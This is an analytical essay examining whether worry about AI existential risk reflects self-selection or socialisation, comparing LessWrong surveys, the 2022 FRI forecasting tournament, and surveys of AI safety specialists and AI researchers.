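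People may also work on AI for reasons other than how high it ranks as a threat, such as because everyone else neglects it. One participant in the 2011 discussion imagined a world in which various other disasters will kill everyone in 2100 unless a friendly AI prevents them. Unfriendly AI isn't the most likely cause of extinction in that world, but building a friendly AI is the only way to survive.

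Donations suggest that such reasons matter. In the 2016 survey, more people named nuclear war than AI as the most likely disaster, 326 against 271. Yet 100 people reported giving $141,793 to MIRI in the previous year, while six reported giving $491 to charities that work against nuclear existential risk. Charities fighting global warming received $13,012 from 53 people. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the questionnaire listed MIRI by name and nuclear charities only as a category. Respondents also reported giving $169,301 to other existential-risk charities, a sum that isn't broken down by danger. Still, the donations are better evidence that LessWrong concentrates on AI than its members' answers about the most likely disaster.

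### Committed members

The same readers may have become more worried about AI as they became more involved in the community. A commenter on *2011 Survey Results* tested this with 822 of the respondents. The commenter combined each person's karma (points other users award for posts and comments), reading of the Sequences and time in the community into one measure of commitment. More committed members named AI as the most likely disaster more often. They also gave humanity a lower chance of reaching 2100 without losing more than 90% of its population.

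Changes in who joined the site could have produced such a pattern. For example, LessWrong grew out of a blog with a libertarian following, and the commenter found that committed members were more libertarian almost entirely because they had been around longer. The result for AI, however, remained when the commenter used only karma and reading, which makes it less likely that the earliest members were simply more worried than later ones.

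The result for AI fits socialisation, because people who had read more of the community's arguments accepted its best-known conclusion more often. But people already worried about AI may have been more willing to read the Sequences or to comment, and unconvinced readers may have left. The commenter also didn't report the size of the difference and judged by eye which disasters accounted for it. In 2013, time in the community had no notable correlation with any of the probabilities readers gave, including humanity's chance of reaching 2100. That analysis doesn't contradict the result for AI, because it used a stricter statistical threshold and left out the question about the most likely disaster.

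### Whether readers overestimate AI

In all five surveys, the median reader gave humanity an 80% chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of people, which implies a 20% risk from all causes combined. None of the surveys recorded how probable readers thought an AI catastrophe was.

This sets rough limits on the probability readers could have given AI. Suppose a reader puts the total risk at 20%, expects at most one such catastrophe and considers only the eight listed disasters. If they name AI as the likeliest, their probability for it must be at least 2.5%, an equal share of the total, and could be as high as 20%. If they name another disaster, their probability for AI can't be above 10% and could be close to zero. Most readers named another disaster, but even an estimate well below 10% could be far too high if the true risk is one in ten thousand.

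Readers' accuracy on questions with known answers doesn't suggest whether they would overestimate or underestimate the probability that AI will kill most of humanity. In 2011, they were asked what year Newton's *Principia* was published. They were 34% confident on average, and 42% of them were right. A year later, they were asked what year the mathematician Thomas Bayes was born. Their average confidence was again 34%, but only about 16% were right. They were underconfident about one date and badly overconfident about the other, and neither question has much to do with estimating the risk from AI.

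## Risk specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Unlike the LessWrong surveys, the tournament asked for the probability of each danger, and about half of its participants were specialists. FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presents superforecasters and experts on particular dangers as two groups with different claims to knowledge about humanity's future.

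Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Among the experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on climate change. The other 15 studied long-run risks to humanity in general.

All participants had to estimate the main dangers, whatever their field, which makes it possible to distinguish general pessimism from worry about one's own subject.

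According to Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction would together lead to good shared estimates. In most categories of risk the two groups did not reach agreement, so the final estimates show how far apart specialists and generalists remained after months of hearing each other's arguments.

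### Questions, stages and prizes

Ezra Karger, a research director at FRI, described the tournament's design in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). His team spent about six months writing definitions, because earlier forecasts of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to human extinction. Participants estimated the probability of two main outcomes, catastrophe and human extinction, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years.

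Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, FRI merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and reasoning and could revise once more. Participants explained their forecasts at every stage and together wrote more than five million words.

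Rewarding accuracy was difficult because a correct forecast of human extinction could not be rewarded. FRI offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. For some of the other questions, it rewarded participants for correctly predicting other participants' answers. Teammates also voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash.

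Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which drew wide public attention to AI. Both groups might give different estimates for AI today.

### How far specialists exceed superforecasters

The table compares the two groups' median estimates. The experts are the specialists in each field for AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and all the experts in the tournament for "any cause". "Natural disasters" means events such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, which none of the expert groups specialized in.

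| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from natural disasters | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2% | 6 |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 10.25% | 4% | 2.6 |
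| Other pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 8.14% | 3.62% | 2.2 |

AI specialists and nuclear specialists each put the risk of extinction from their own subject at between seven and eight times the superforecasters' estimate. If AI specialists were unusually prone to exaggerate their subject, their ratio should be larger than the nuclear specialists' ratio, but it is hardly larger. The similarity could mean that people who fear a danger tend to go into the field that studies it, whichever danger it is, or that specialists in both fields know something the superforecasters don't. It could also be a coincidence, since the nuclear figure is based on about a dozen people.

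The gaps are very different in percentage points, at 2.6 points for AI and less than half a point for nuclear war. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the better measure depends on the use. Expected deaths are the probability multiplied by the number of people who would die, so an eightfold difference in probability gives an eightfold difference in expected deaths. The percentage itself matters to someone who wants to keep a risk below 5%. Ratios are more informative for the self-selection argument.

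The gap between experts and superforecasters on biological risks depends heavily on the death toll being forecast. FRI asked about extinction from pathogens in a separate survey rather than in the main tournament, because it worried that the discussion could spread dangerous information. The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 was 0.01%. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, converted both groups' forecasts into an annual extinction risk for the period when new biological weapons are available. The experts' rate was 0.02286% a year, 143 times the superforecasters' 0.00016%. Over fifty years, those rates would add up to about 1.1% and 0.008%.

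That conversion requires assumptions about when the dangerous period begins and is meant to exclude scenarios in which AI transforms the world first, so the ratio of 143 is less reliable than those in the table. But it is so much larger than 2.6, the ratio for an engineered pathogen that kills over 1% of humanity, that the assumptions are unlikely to explain all of the difference. Biological specialists and superforecasters agree fairly closely that a terrible pandemic could happen, and disagree mainly about whether one could kill everybody.

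For AI, most of the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' extinction estimates comes from their disagreement about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe at all. Dividing each group's median extinction estimate by its median catastrophe estimate gives a rough idea of how often it expects an AI catastrophe to cause extinction. The results are similar, at 25% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. They are only approximate because the median forecaster may be a different person for each question.

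The gaps change when the experts are compared with the public instead of with superforecasters. FRI also surveyed members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 2% from AI and 2% from nuclear war. The AI experts' estimate was only one and a half times the public's, and the nuclear experts' estimate was about a quarter of the public's. The nuclear experts therefore saw more risk than the superforecasters did, but less than the public.

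The public's numbers are a poor standard, however, because they depend heavily on how the question is asked. When FRI asked the public about extinction from all causes by 2100 in percentages, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million. Specialists and superforecasters are more used to probabilities, and many of the specialists already had a number in mind, so the format probably affected them less. The tournament didn't test this. If the format affected the specialists even ten times as much as the superforecasters, it could account for the whole own-field gap for AI.

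Individuals within each group also disagreed far more than the groups did with each other. Of the 29 AI experts who estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, 27 gave figures spread fairly evenly between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. The superforecasters' answers covered eleven orders of magnitude, and some superforecasters answered exactly zero.

Almost no AI experts put the risk below 1 in 1,000. This looks like self-selection that filters out only people who consider the danger negligible, because they either don't enter the field or don't sign up for a tournament about extinction. Studying AI could also produce this pattern if it convinces people that the risk is at least that high. But the experts' estimates still differ widely, so what they have learned from studying AI leaves a great deal to personal judgement.

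### Whether each group puts its own risk first

The superforecasters, who had no specialty to favor, also ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction. Their median estimates of extinction by 2100 were 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear war, 0.01% for engineered pathogens and 0.004% for natural disasters. AI's top ranking therefore doesn't come only from AI specialists. The specialists and superforecasters disagree much more about the probability of extinction from AI than about its rank.

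The ranking depends on the deadline. Superforecasters rated nuclear war more likely than AI to cause extinction by 2030, with medians of 0.001% and 0.0001%, but rated AI more likely to do so by 2050, at 0.03% against 0.01%. LessWrong's question had the same 2100 deadline as the tournament's but didn't require extinction, so its results don't contradict the superforecasters' forecasts.

It is harder to tell whether the other specialists put their own risk first. FRI's headline figures give each group's estimate only for the risk it specialises in, so they include nuclear experts' estimate for nuclear war but not for AI. The nuclear experts' median for nuclear extinction was 0.55%. For nuclear war to rank first by median, their figure for AI extinction would have to be below that, and 0.55% is only about one and a half times the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI. That is possible, but it would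 mean that nuclear experts, whose median for nuclear extinction was more than seven times the superforecasters', were hardly more worried than superforecasters about AI.

A calculation from the data FRI released also gives a median of 3% by 2100 for the nuclear experts, but its label confusingly mentions both nuclear war and AI. If the 3% refers to nuclear war, it is more than five times the 0.55% that FRI reports for the same experts. If it refers to AI, it is consistent with the 0.55% and means that the nuclear experts consider extinction from AI more than five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. Their estimate for AI would then be exactly the same as the AI experts'. The AI reading fits the numbers better, but the calculation includes 14 nuclear experts and FRI's report lists 12, so there may be another mistake.

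If nuclear experts also put AI first, attachment to one's own subject can't explain the AI specialists' ranking. But their agreement still wouldn't be independent confirmation, because many of the tournament's experts, whatever they worked on, came from a movement in which AI was already a prominent concern.

### Correlated pessimism

Clancy's report is about whether faster scientific progress is good for the world. The answer depended partly on whether he used the experts' or the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk. One reason he preferred the superforecasters' estimates is that participants who worried about one danger tended to worry about the rest, which he calls "correlated pessimism".

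Some of this correlation is reasonable. AI may make it easier to design a biological weapon, for example, so someone who expects AI to advance quickly has grounds to worry about both. To test whether such links explained the whole correlation, Clancy looked at a danger with no obvious connection to AI. Participants had estimated the probability that natural causes, such as an asteroid, a solar flare or a supervolcano, would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The third of participants most worried about AI put this at 0.14%, 14 times the 0.01% estimated by the least worried third.

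Attachment to one's own risk would not produce this pattern. A person who works on AI and wants it to seem important has no reason to raise their estimate for asteroids, and might even lower it, since work on asteroids competes with work on AI for attention and money. A general tendency to expect disaster would raise both estimates. Clancy thinks it plausible that pessimists select themselves into these specialties because they are especially likely to want to learn about catastrophes.

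The superforecasters could instead be too optimistic about everything. Clancy finds this less likely, because he sees no reason why people who underestimate catastrophes would be drawn to forecasting tournaments or do well in them. A superforecaster who is too optimistic in general will also get some predictions wrong and learn from them, whereas a specialist in extinction may go a whole career without such correction. That argument seems right for elections and commodity prices but is less convincing for very rare disasters, because someone who wrongly puts a 1% risk at 0.01% will almost always appear to have been right.

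Clancy's two groups are the participants most and least worried about AI. Each could include both specialists and superforecasters, so comparing the groups does not show how specialists differ from superforecasters. When FRI compared experts and superforecasters directly on extinction from natural disasters, their medians were nearly identical, at about 0.004%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he had thought the experts might be more concerned about everything, but that this result showed they were not.

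By this comparison, general pessimism explains none of the own-field gap for AI, which stays at nearly eightfold.

But estimates of extinction from natural disasters may not reveal pessimism, because humanity's long survival and the counts of nearby asteroids give everyone roughly the same starting point. Karger suggested that the groups agreed because they could rely on historical data. Pessimism can affect an estimate more when there is no such record, as with AI. Clancy's question about the death of 10% of humanity requires more guesswork than the extinction question, because people have to imagine how well societies would cope with famine after an eruption or an impact.

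That guesswork also allows a more charitable explanation of the correlation. Karger mentions that participants may differ in how fragile they think the world is. Someone who expects governments to respond badly to emergencies will give higher estimates for volcanoes, pandemics and AI alike. That opinion may be mistaken, but evidence can support it, and it differs from a gloomy temperament.

People also differ in how they report very small probabilities. If two participants both consider a disaster extremely unlikely, one may never go below 0.1% while the other writes 0.001%. The first will look a hundred times as worried about every remote danger, although the two may hardly disagree. Some of the 14-fold difference could therefore reflect how people express doubt more than what they fear.

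The correlation in people's pessimism across risks is therefore good evidence that individuals bring a general outlook to these questions, but weaker evidence that this outlook explains why specialists gave higher estimates than superforecasters.

One of Clancy's two other reasons for preferring the superforecasters is that specialists have not done better in the few comparable cases he could find. In a survey about the effects of economic development programmes after two to nine years, academics and superforecasters made equally accurate single guesses, but superforecasters were better at giving a range that contained the answer. A 2014 report led by Gary Ackerman collected specialists' estimates of how many biological attacks various groups would carry out between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their ranges add up to 2.75 expected attacks, and the low ends add up to 1.23. There was apparently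 one attack. Clancy calls this evidence scant, and a single attack is quite compatible with an expectation of 2.75.

Overall, he gives about a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are right rather than the experts, especially about extinction. Weighting the two groups' annual estimates of biological extinction risk accordingly gives an average of about 0.006%, which is 36 times the superforecasters' estimate and a quarter of the experts'. The experts' estimate is over a hundred times the superforecasters', so even a roughly 1 in 4 chance that it is right accounts for almost all of the average.

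### Who agreed to take part

To find experts, FRI contacted organisations that work on existential risk, university departments, and academic and corporate research labs. It also advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest, and two analysts independently judged their expertise based on their publications and work history. A third person settled disagreements. The selected experts ranged from well-published AI researchers to graduate students in synthetic biology.

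This process screened for relevant expertise, but it couldn't make the experts representative of their fields. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A typical scientist who studies nuclear weapons or infectious diseases has probably never been to one. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

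The own-field gaps may therefore reflect membership of effective altruism as well as specialisation. Suppose half of a field's experts in the tournament belong to the movement and put a risk at 5%, while the other half put it at 0.5%. Their median could be anywhere between those figures, and recruiting a few more people from either half would move it to that half's figure. Comparing experts who had attended a meetup with experts in the same field who had not would help to separate the two influences, although splitting the 12 nuclear specialists this way would leave very few in each group.

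Who chose to take part may also have affected the estimates. Karger says the experts most alarmed about a danger may have preferred to work on preventing it rather than spend some 50 hours on a tournament. Three superforecasters told him they would not participate because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks and that forecasting them would be no fun. If both tendencies were common, the participating experts were less worried than their colleagues and the participating superforecasters more worried than theirs, so the real gap between the groups would be wider than the measured one.

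Karger is not very concerned about losing the most worried experts, because the tournament's estimates are similar to those in earlier expert surveys. This similarity is only limited reassurance, since people who answer surveys about extinction may have selected themselves in the same way each time.

The experts also dropped out at a much higher rate than the superforecasters, 51% compared with 19%. Superforecasters normally spend months on forecasting questions as a pastime, but this is an unusual commitment for a biologist with a laboratory to run. The biologists who stayed may be unusually open to unconventional ideas, including the idea that humanity could die out this century. The organizers could have checked this with personality tests or a third group of equally busy academics from unrelated fields. Without such a check, the dropout rates are a reason for caution about the experts'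 medians, but they don't show whether the medians are too high or too low.

### Why months of argument changed so little

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. This is relevant to socialisation because, if hearing a community's arguments were enough to make people share its fears, the superforecasters should have become considerably more worried about AI, but their median estimate stayed at 0.38%.

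The tournament, however, gave superforecasters only mild exposure to the arguments. They read them in comment threads, among teammates who mostly shared their doubts, and nobody's job or friendships depended on the answer. Some participants later recalled making less effort by the time the two groups met, after months of work on other stages, and one thought written comments were a poor way to discuss such complicated subjects. The result suggests that arguments alone rarely convert sceptical outsiders, but the tournament didn't test the company and rewards through which a community can influence people who belong to it for years.

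More time would probably not have produced agreement. Karger also described to Rodriguez and Harris a later debate between AI sceptics and people concerned about AI, in which participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and barely converged.

Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely when events were unlikely to prove them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. One would expect this pattern from people who become less careful when nobody can check their answers, but also from people who sincerely believe that AI will be harmless until it becomes much more capable.

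The same proponents overestimated how worried other participants were about AI in the long run. The timing of the danger makes this error harder to explain, since the error concerns what other people believe. Members of a worried community may assume its concerns are widely shared because most of the people they talk to share them. That would be an effect of their social circle, but misjudging other people's opinions doesn't necessarily mean they misjudged AI.

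Clancy's remaining reason to trust lower estimates comes from these predictions of other people's answers. Among superforecasters, the fifth who predicted others' answers best put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, and the fifth who predicted them worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy reasons that people who predict others' answers well probably understand those people's arguments better, and the better predictors tend to be less worried.

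A simpler explanation may be that people often assume others think roughly as they do. The groups' medians were 1% and 6%, so an expert who believes 32% and expects others to be similar will miss both badly, while one who believes 1.1% will be close to the superforecasters without understanding anyone's reasoning. The experts with the worst predictions would then be those whose own opinions are furthest from everyone else's. Since a minority is sometimes right, their skill at predicting opinion would be a doubtful guide to their skill at predicting extinction.

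### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, on subjects such as AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

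Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That is roughly the difference between the middle of the field and the 3rd percentile. But individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, assuming nothing will change and extending the current trend. Many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't occur, which suits both methods. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's forecasts, but even the median didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

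The two groups tied overall but differed on AI. Four of the questions concerned AI's performance on three language-model benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
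| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results are far from independent, because faster progress than expected in language models contributed to all of them. The evidence in the experts' favour is therefore probably closer to what a single question provides than to the ratio of about 65 to 1 that would come from multiplying the four ratios if the results were independent.

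The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

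In both fields, the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did. This fits AI Impacts' suggestion that people who expect fast progress in a subject are more likely to go into it. Such people will seem to be good forecasters only when their field advances quickly. Six results are too few to establish the pattern, but they are a reason not to conclude from the AI questions alone that specialists forecast better.

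The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions about 2024 with their estimates of long-run risks, including extinction by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accuracy on the 2024 questions therefore does little to help an outsider decide whose estimates for 2100 to trust.

One reason is that worried and unworried participants had made similar short-range forecasts, so the results could hardly favour either group. Karger had expected this in 2024. He compared the problem to looking at the start of a curve, where it is hard to tell a line that will stay flat from one that will soon rise steeply.

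The questions that resolved were also about what AI can do, and the groups had disagreed less about that than about its consequences. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, which FRI defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. They expected an AI to have written at least three New York Times bestsellers by 2038 and 2050, respectively. But the AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave a 2% to 3% chance. Someone who learns that AI is progressing faster than they thought may move their date for advanced AI ten years earlier and still think that regulation will keep it under control.

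More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters' estimates of AI progress will deserve less trust. Their estimate of extinction will be harder to judge, because extinction also depends on whether people can control AGI and whether they choose to use it.

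## AI safety specialists compared with AI researchers at large

Many of the tournament's AI experts had ties to effective altruism, so we can't infer from their estimates what people who took up AI for other reasons think of its dangers. Most AI researchers presumably entered the field because they liked the technical problems or the pay. If self-selection explains why AI safety specialists are worried, these researchers should be much less worried.

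### People who chose to work on AI risk

In May 2021, an employee of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. Most of them were at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy, or research centres at Oxford and Berkeley. Forty-four people (about 38%) responded.

Both questions concerned the chance that the value of the future will be "drastically less than it could have been". The median estimate was 20% for this happening because humanity does too little technical AI safety research, and 30% for it happening because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The means were about 30% and 40%.

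That outcome is much broader than extinction, and the questions set no deadline. Someone could count a future in which humanity flourishes but misses out on something far better. One respondent said their estimate would have been lower if the questions had covered only terrible futures.

The organiser warned that people's opinions might have affected whether they responded. Some respondents may also have seen an online discussion in which the organiser argued that the risk was high. MIRI's staff are known for high estimates, but they were only slightly overrepresented. They made up 15% of the people who received the questions and 19% of the respondents who named an employer. Seventeen respondents did not name one.

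In 2017, the survey's organiser predicted that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at five organisations would put more than 10% on a claim much like the first question. In the survey, 11 of 19 (58%) did. So even an insider overestimated how worried colleagues were, as the strongest proponents of AI risk did in the tournament. The other eight specialists gave 10% or less, which doesn't fit a field that only very worried people enter.

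More recent figures come from the Summit on Existential Security, an event for leaders in work on existential risk. In February 2026, its organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers were between 14% and 50%.

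This question covered every cause, not only AI. It also combined extinction and disempowerment, which some respondents wanted to separate. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

The organisers said the respondents were self-selected and probably leaned towards people who had already decided these risks deserve attention. They added that publishing only the answers of people who consented introduced further bias. They gave no response rate. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had given them memos by prominent members of the same circle before polling them. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The memos are more likely to have affected opinions about what to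 fund than estimates of extinction risk, which most attendees had presumably held for years.

The attendees did not simply want more funding for the work AI safety is best known for. On average, they leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of takeover by a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with human ones). Forty-three of the 59 wanted more effort on the risk that people use AI to seize power. When asked to name up to three kinds of work that most needed much more money and staff, only 15% chose technical AI safety research. The most popular choices were advocacy and policy, though many attendees may work on those.

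No respondent gave a probability below 5%, which fits selection by belief, whether people selected themselves or the organisers did so through their invitations.

### AI researchers at large

The lowest answer at the summit was about the same as the median answer among ordinary AI researchers. AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 people in 2023 who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, according to its *FAQ* about its survey methods. It offered them $50 each, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%.

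AI Impacts asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question. The median was 5% for future AI advances in general, 10% for human inability to control advanced AI, and 5% for AI advances within the next 100 years. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than the outcome from AI advances in general. Different people answered each version, so no respondent contradicted themselves, but the result shows how rough these numbers are.

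The summit's median is five times the 5% that researchers gave for the next 100 years. Some of that gap must come from the wording, because the summit's question also covered nuclear war, pandemics and everything else. More than two years of AI progress also separate the surveys. The 2021 median of 30% for AI that doesn't do what its users intended is six times the researchers' 5%, but it covers a broader outcome. If both groups answered the same question, the specialists' estimate would probably be a few times the ordinary researchers' estimate. That is a considerable difference, but the ordinary researchers are worried too. Their 5% is above the 3% that the tournament's AI experts gave, although those experts were forecasting extinction alone.

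A survey by University College London (UCL) seems to contradict this. It put an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", to more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk, which was not among the ten most common worries. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Karanam calls this a corrective to media hype about extinction.

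### Likelihood and worry

Both surveys could be accurate, even about the same people. A researcher might put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction but worry most about AI flooding the internet with false information, because she thinks that is 95% likely and it has already begun. If all AI researchers were like her, AI Impacts would find a median extinction estimate of 5%, and UCL would find that nobody worries most about extinction.

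The UCL team also split related worries into separate categories. Another 4.0% of answers mentioned the alignment or control of AI, and 1.0% mentioned human disempowerment, which AI Impacts counted together with extinction. Adding these to the 3.4% gives at most 8.4%, still a small minority. The total could be lower because some answers mentioned several worries, which is why the percentages for all the categories add up to about 137%.

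The imaginary researcher may sincerely believe her 5% without thinking about it much. A sceptic could reasonably doubt that she does, since a 5% chance of extinction far outweighs misinformation in expected deaths, but people don't usually worry in proportion to expected deaths. The UCL result is therefore good evidence of what AI researchers think about, but weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is.

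The closest evidence on what worries AI risk specialists most comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study conducted in late 2025 with 272 specialists from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. Saeri and colleagues asked the specialists which three of 24 listed risks concerned them most over the next five years.

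The specialists' answers were widely spread. The most popular choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% put in their top three, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. Deliberate misuse and false information are therefore near the top for both these specialists and the researchers in the UCL survey. The five-year limit leaves out later dangers, as LessWrong's 2100 deadline did, but many people who work on AI risk don't work on extinction.

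The specialists also estimated how likely each of the 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance. Saeri and colleagues set a much lower threshold than the tournament did, counting a million deaths or a loss of over $100 billion as a catastrophe. These estimates are therefore weak evidence about the chance of extinction.

The specialists' estimates may also be too high. Invitations and nominations by colleagues brought in 163 of the 272 specialists, and the others presumably came through professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who put themselves forward may be more worried than other experts. The specialists also estimated severity only for the risks they knew about, which could raise the figures further and makes it impossible to calculate an own-field gap.

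One result doesn't fit the idea that specialists exaggerate the risks they study. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth when all the specialists chose their main concerns, but 20th by the severity ratings of specialists in that subject. Choosing a concern is different from rating its severity, so this is only a hint that those specialists were less alarmed by overreliance than their colleagues were.

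### Who answers a survey about AI

The median from AI Impacts' 2023 survey could be far too high if unworried researchers tended to ignore the invitation, since 85% of those contacted did not take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, read the questions and declined because he thought many were written from the perspective of people who fear an AI apocalypse. Some questions also asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but later regretted it because the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction. Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from backers of effective altruism.

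In an online discussion of the results, another critic noted that some leading medical journals want survey response rates above 60%, and doubted that the survey provided much evidence about AI researchers in general.

Unworried people could be missing because they never started the survey or because they dropped out partway, and dropping out is easier to check. In 2023, about 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. AI Impacts works out the worst case, in which 100 people start and the five who leave are the least worried. The true median is then the 50th person from the bottom, who is the 45th of the 95 remaining, or at about the 47th percentile of the recorded answers. If the least worried 5% of those who remain also skip the question, the true median is at about the 45th percentile. The answer at both percentiles is still 5%, because so many people gave that round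 number. Dropouts therefore can't explain the result.

That calculation doesn't cover people who never started. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people had no obvious reason to stay away because of their views on extinction. Some might have recognised AI Impacts or followed links to its earlier surveys. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction first appeared on the third. Dietterich shows that some people do decline because of the questions. In 2024, AI Impacts let people who declined explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them said they declined partly out of concern about the consequences of such research.

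About 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. In the online discussion, a defender of the survey suggested that the share among all researchers would be half that if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as everyone else. More exactly, it would be 18%. With an overall response rate of 15%, about a third of the worried researchers would have had to respond, compared with one in nine of the rest. The defender found such a gap implausible for an invitation that didn't mention risk, because even differences such as seniority changed response rates by a factor of only about 1.5. If worry had an effect of that size, the 40% would fall to 31%.

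This argument seems right about the share of worried researchers, but the median is less reliable. About half of the respondents gave 5% or more. If researchers with that view were three times as likely to respond as the others, the true median would be below 5%, and only a quarter of all researchers would share it, though that would still be a lot of people.

AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people, which gives a better check on whether worried enthusiasts produced the result. Only about 10% called the subject a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. These respondents are unlikely to have answered a long questionnaire because of their interest in the subject.

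The same check makes the 5% a weaker forecast, since many of the people who gave it had hardly thought about the question. Dietterich doubts that most respondents did a careful risk analysis. They may also have written 5% to mean a tiny chance, as some members of the public seemed to do in FRI's experiment with different answer formats. AI Impacts replies that people who think the chance is almost zero would write 0% or 1%, and that many respondents gave 10% or more. That is a fair reply, but it assumes that researchers would give roughly the same answers in a different format, and nobody has tested this on them.

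Some known biases are small or work in the opposite direction. Women were about two-thirds as likely to respond as researchers in general and expected less extreme outcomes. However, they made up only around a tenth of the researchers. People with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to respond, and those who responded gave higher estimates of the risk.

Critics who prefer the UCL result should hold it to the same standard. AI Impacts gives a 4% response rate for a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which was 53% larger than its own and appears to be the UCL survey. If so, the 96% who didn't respond could have different worries from those who did.

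### An attempt to reach the people who refused

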